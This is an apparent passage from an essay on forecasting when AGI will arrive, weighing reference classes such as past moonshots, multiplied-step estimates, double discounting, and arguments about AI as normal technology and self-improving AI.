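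His example was Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Silver gave each a 50 percent chance, or 1.6 percent overall. After Trump had passed four, Silver's estimates implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets had him at 74 percent, and he won. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that forecasters who won't give any step a very high probability can push the estimate for anything toward zero.

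Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also leaves out every route that skips a step. If five independent steps have a 70 percent chance each but any four of them would be enough, the chance of success is 53 percent instead of 17 percent. A critic in the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* made this objection by analogy. The sum of five random quantities has an even chance of being above average, but requiring each of the five to be above average would lower the estimate to 1 in 32. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips.

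One of the paper's authors replied that the estimate already uses conditional probabilities, and that some of the steps would be far less likely without progress in the others. In principle, that answers the objection about dependence, but conditional probabilities can't account for a route that the list leaves out. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* also makes a better argument for strict steps. If training the first AGI takes an enormous number of chips, AGI can't help build those chips, though weaker or more expensive AI might.

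*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which is inflating a probability by listing many ways for something to happen. Five independent routes to AGI, each with a 20 percent chance, would give a 67 percent chance that at least one works. But if all five depended on the same missing insight, that chance could be as low as 20 percent.

Davidson also tried treating AGI as several tasks that all had to succeed, and this slightly raised his estimate for 2036, from 4.2 to 5.4 percent with two tasks. He had kept the chance of success in the first century fixed, so making early success less likely left more probability for later years. Much of the dispute about multiplying steps is about how many remain. Davidson made no assumption about this, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in effect said that nearly all of their steps did.

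### Why the answers differ

We can compare the methods that use the claim by how strong the claim would have to be as evidence to move us from 4 percent to each method's answer. We measure that strength by how many times more likely the speaker is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

| Method | Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | How many times likelier the claim must be if true |
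|---|---|---|
| Davidson's prior, X = 50 | 4% | 1 |
| Claim as evidence | 6% | 1.5 |
| Average of log-odds | 17% | 4.9 |
| Date stretched by about 2 | 24% | 7.7 |
| Average of probabilities | 27% | 8.9 |
| Claim at face value | 50% | 24 |

Stretching the date halves the speaker's probability, but for someone who accepts the 4 percent, it still gives the speaker a lot of credit. To justify that credit, a leader who made the claim in 90 percent of the worlds where it was true would have to make it in fewer than 12 percent of the worlds where it was false, which is hard to believe of company leaders as a group.

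A forecaster who still finds 24 percent sensible probably thinks 4 percent is too low a starting point given what AI can already do. That is a reasonable view, but it is about AI rather than the speaker. The two methods give such different results because a stretch factor corrects the speaker's forecast for optimism but keeps the knowledge of AI behind it, while Davidson's prior leaves that knowledge out.

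Multiplying steps isn't in the table because that method doesn't use the claim. Its result of 17 percent matches the log-odds average only by coincidence.

### Discounting the same claim twice

The speaker may have already adjusted for the record, in which case discounting the published forecast corrects for the same optimism twice. Suppose the company's own analysis pointed to AGI in three years, but its leader said five because such projects usually run late. Applying a stretch factor of 2 to the original three years gives a median of six years and a 43 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2031. Applying it to the published five years gives a median of ten years and a 24 percent chance by the same date.

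NASA's Moon landing is a real example of how this could happen. The engineers' internal target had a stretch factor of 1.3, but Webb added two years to it before Kennedy made the public promise. Someone who applied the same factor to the public deadline would have expected the landing in 1972, three years after it actually happened.

Double counting can also happen within a single method. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this problem with Davidson (2021), in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*. Davidson had chosen a low first-trial probability partly because AGI was "highly ambitious", but Sempere suspected that people know this only because decades of research have failed to produce it. If so, counting those decades again as failed trials would use the same evidence twice. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since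 it would automate nearly all work, but he accepted that knowing about the failures might have made his range too conservative.

The size of the error depends on X. If a forecaster chose X already knowing about the 64 failures up to 2020, only the six since then should count. With X at 50, the chance by 2031 becomes 5 ÷ (49 + 6 + 5), or 8.3 percent, about twice the original 4.0 percent. With X at 300, it rises only from 1.3 to 1.6 percent.

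Multiplying the probabilities of several steps creates even more chances to repeat a discount. One co-author defended the 60 percent given to algorithms in the 0.4 percent estimate by citing AI scientists' long record of overconfidence. That is a fair use of the record if it is applied only once. Suppose someone gives each of five steps an 87 percent chance, for 50 percent overall, and then cuts each step's chance by a tenth because technology tends to be late. The overall figure drops to 30 percent. With ten steps, the same cut would take 50 percent down to 17 percent.

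Combining methods can also discount twice for the same difficulty. Stretching the date gives 24 percent. Averaging that with Davidson's 4 percent gives 14 percent, or 10 percent if the average is taken in log-odds. Either result is probably too low for anyone who trusts both inputs, because the inputs overlap. Averaging might be reasonable if the stretch factor measured only the speaker's optimism and the prior measured only how hard AGI is, but past projects ran late partly because the work was hard.

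## Does AI belong among these projects?

A forecaster who stretches an AI company's date to match the delays of past moonshots is relying on this argument:

1. AI timeline claims resemble the promises that moonshot leaders made.
2. Those promises usually came true late, if at all.
3. People should therefore discount AI timeline claims.

The record clearly supports the second premise only for downstream goals. Half of the deliverables arrived on time, and a claim about AGI is closer to promising a deliverable than a downstream goal. The discount might therefore be small even if AI were exactly like the moonshots.

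The first premise is harder to judge, because any two projects are alike in some ways. The comparison depends on whether AI shares the features that made some moonshots late.

### One forecast, many classes

A single event belongs to many classes, and an outcome that is common in one can be rare in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hassabis's forecast that AGI will arrive by late 2029 could go in any of these classes:

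| Class | Share that came true on time |
|---|---|
| Moonshot deliverables | 5 of 10 |
| Moonshot deliverables that got most of their funding | 5 of 7 |
| Moonshot downstream goals | 2 of 8 |
| Self-driving forecasts from 2012–2017, counting service in several large cities as success | 2 of 17 |
| Computing and communication advances that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely in 1967 | About 80% |

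Choosing the reference class that fits most closely doesn't solve the problem, because the class that best fits Hassabis's forecast contains only that forecast, and nobody knows its outcome yet.

Philosophers have often treated the reference class problem as a flaw in the theory that defines an event's probability as how often events of that kind happen. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the main rival theories have versions of the same problem. He suggests treating every probability as conditional. On that view, we would speak of the chance of AGI by 2029 given, for example, that it is a well-funded deliverable. But he concedes that this doesn't tell people which condition to use when they have to act.

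*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* is more optimistic about choosing a reference class when someone makes many predictions at once. An insurer with thousands of customers, for example, can check which ways of grouping them predict claims best. The paper accepts that statistics can't settle the choice for an individual case, and AGI will arrive only once.

### The argument over the outside view

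Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2005, using Kahneman's curriculum team as their example. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) agreed that the outside view had worked for the curriculum, where the reference class was obvious, but insisted that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought that people who offer one tend to pick their analogies after deciding on the answer.

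Hanson proposed collecting predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything before them, then counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't choose predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. In a reply with the same title, Hanson (2005) admitted that choosing data selectively can bias the result, but argued that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

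The instability of AI forecasts gives Hanson some support. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how expected dates moved much closer after the first reasoning models came out. In the second half of 2025 they moved back, and ended up later than they had been before the models' release.

An outside view can also count against the sceptics. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson used four past jumps in the speed of growth as his reference class: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the human population doubled every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each kind of growth was 57 to 267 times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three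 weeks and three months, and Hanson's own estimate was a week to a month. He thought the next jump might already be overdue.

Yudkowsky called this trading of rival classes "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One blogger had compared belief in a coming superintelligence to prophecies of a new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky answered that he could just as easily compare self-improving AI to the origin of life.

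He does trust the outside view when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. Student essays meet that condition. In one study, students expected to finish ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was when they said they usually finished.

AI arguably belongs among these projects, but only because the moonshots differ so much among themselves. A vaccine has little more in common with a fusion reactor than AI does. But the moonshots' stretch factors run from 0.6 to about 16, so a forecaster can learn little from them about the stretch factor of the next project. This justifies putting a wide range around any discounted date, but not ignoring the record.

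Part of the disagreement is about what "outside view" means. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, listed the methods that people around him called by that name, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and thought the other methods benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He wanted people to drop the term and name their method. Doubling every AI date because things generally take longer than expected would be "bias correction", and Kokotajlo's own example of this ends with the speaker admitting that they should look for data.

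Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class with a smaller sample and weaker similarities. By his standards, comparing AI with one moonshot is an analogy, while a set of eighteen promises from a handful of fields is somewhere between an analogy and a reference class.

### How AI differs from the late projects

Forecasters can ask which features of past moonshots went with delay and whether AI has them, which is better than choosing a reference class by its name. AI looks better than fusion on most of these features, but each advantage has limits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe many of these limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had enormous effects over several decades.

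AI researchers can test many ideas in software within days, while fusion researchers may wait decades for a new machine. But the makers of self-driving cars found that learning is much slower on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever AI must learn from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials.

The contrast in funding is even sharper. Congress cut the American magnetic fusion budget by a third in 1996. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a notably bold essay in 2024, expected too little. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* compares his projection of $520 billion of AI infrastructure spending in 2026 with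 an actual pace of $650 billion to $700 billion.

Lack of money is therefore unlikely to delay AI for now. But some of this spending pays for running existing models, and ITER is still unfinished even though its members paid for construction. The money could also run out. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

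AI researchers can also measure progress along the way, as the genome project did by counting bases. But the genome project had promised finished bases, whereas a benchmark score is only a stand-in for useful work. The language model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it could practise law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easiest tasks to score tend to be the least like professional work. The same problem affects forecasts. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 at 95 percent, but the site defined parity by exam questions in maths, physics and computer science.

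Average scores can also hide how reliable a system is. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan compared two AI agents that both score 70 percent. One always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, so a company can safely give it those. The other may fail at any task, so someone has to check all its work. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

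Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of sequencing a genome fell about 1.8-fold a year between 2001 and 2022, but genome medicine ran late because the price of sequencing was not the main obstacle.

Commercial incentives are the best reason to keep discounting AI timeline claims, because if a company can make a finished result sound better than it was, it can do the same with a predicted date. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. They still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work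 alone for long periods.

Some of what people at AI companies say is not a sales pitch. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could coordinate it. Saying this could displease Anthropic's investors, but a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also attract investors, so his statement is only weak evidence that his forecasts are unbiased.

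### AI that speeds up AI research

None of the moonshots produced something that could take over the research. A fusion experiment can't design the next one, but Clark thinks people might soon build an AI system that can develop its own successor. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. If it does, delays in projects where people did all the research could be a poor guide to AI timelines.

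Narayanan objects that "recursive self-improvement" covers very different things. It could mean that a model suggests many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which he considers a grander version of what older software already did. It could also mean that AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects AI to improve itself mainly where a computer can check the result, as with speed and efficiency, and says that today's models seem nowhere near the great creative leaps of human science. He allows for a few exceptions in narrow areas, such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI's results in mathematics since his talk weaken his argument about creativity, though computers can also check proofs.

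A better objection is that speeding up one part of a job has limited effect on the whole. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work to begin with. They also have to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for it. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If coding is a third of the work at Anthropic, the fourfold coding speed-up its staff reported would make the work as a whole about 1.3 times as fast (1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/12)). Even instant coding would make it only 1.5 times as fast.

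METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the old pace, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That is a speed-up of 1.8 from AI alone, which is above Narayanan's limit. If the estimate is right, AI is already helping with much more than code, or coding makes up more of AI research than of other software work. But METR would not have been surprised by a pace of only 1.3 times the old one. The speed-up from AI alone would then be about 1.24, well within the limit.

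### From capability to the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that after a model works, companies still have to build products with it, people have to start using them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. They expect this to take decades. That is their median outcome, and they don't give probabilities.

Their main example is the electrification of factories. Owners first swapped steam power for electric power without changing much else, and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. This took about 40 years from the opening of Thomas Edison's first central power station.

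Safety slows progress further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness.

Adoption can also look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study Narayanan and Kapoor cite put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of AI's share of working hours. At that rate, using AI for half of all working hours would raise productivity by 12.5 percent. Over ten years, that is about 1.2 percent a year, which would be a major boom but not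 an industrial revolution. Today's models are much better, so the gain per hour may be larger.

Productivity figures for 2026 don't yet show a transformation. Nonfarm business output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, an increase at the low end of the range for the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Derek Thompson, a journalist who admires the essay, notes that employment and wages are still rising even in jobs that recently seemed vulnerable to AI.

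Critics of the essay can accept all of this. AI Futures Project argues that self-improvement will produce models so capable that present-day limits no longer matter, and slow growth in 2026 is compatible with that argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but the reason for its popularity has no bearing on whether it is correct. Narayanan himself says that his framework holds unless a discontinuity, such as self-improvement, breaks the pattern. The two sides disagree about how likely such a break is and whether it would remove obstacles outside the laboratory. This year's productivity figures can't settle either question.

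### Should cures get a larger discount than AGI?

The case for a larger discount is that a cure needs everything AGI needs and much more. Narayanan notes that developing a medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. If AGI arrived on Hassabis's schedule, in late 2028 or 2029, and designed new drugs at once, trials of that length would end between 2038 and 2044. The midpoint is about 15 years after Amodei suggested that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, which is twice the midpoint of his range. This estimate assumes that AGI isn't delayed and that every drug works the first time. The genome project also supports a larger discount, because it finished its sequence early while genome medicine lagged.

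The two may not be so sharply separate. AGI could, by definition, do the planning and analysis that slow both research and adoption. Governments and companies can also shorten trials when they want a result badly enough, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines. And the evidence that downstream goals run later comes from only 18 promises, several of them about the same diseases.

Trials might get faster, which is a good reason to widen the range of dates for cures, but it doesn't justify treating cures like benchmark scores. The rapid spread of the virus helped speed up the Covid-19 trials, but researchers testing a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease have to wait to see who develops it, however good the AI that designed the drug.

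It helps to discount each stage separately. Suppose a company promises AGI in three years and cures seven years after that:

| What runs late | AGI arrives after | Cures arrive after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | 10 years |
| AGI takes twice as long | 6 years | 13 years |
| The medical work takes twice as long | 3 years | 17 years |
| Both take twice as long | 6 years | 20 years |

Someone who doubles the whole ten years assumes that both stages run late. For economic effects, the stages may not come in this order. Narayanan thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they stopped improving, because people would gradually find ways around the obstacles to using them. On his view, a long delay to AGI would not mean an equally long delay to transformative AI.

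Harm can also arrive sooner than benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can use AI to do damage without waiting for organisations to adopt it, which is a slow process. They think society can prepare by strengthening its defences, but that takes time too. Someone planning for misuse should therefore start from the date the capability arrives, without adding the delays expected for cures or productivity gains.
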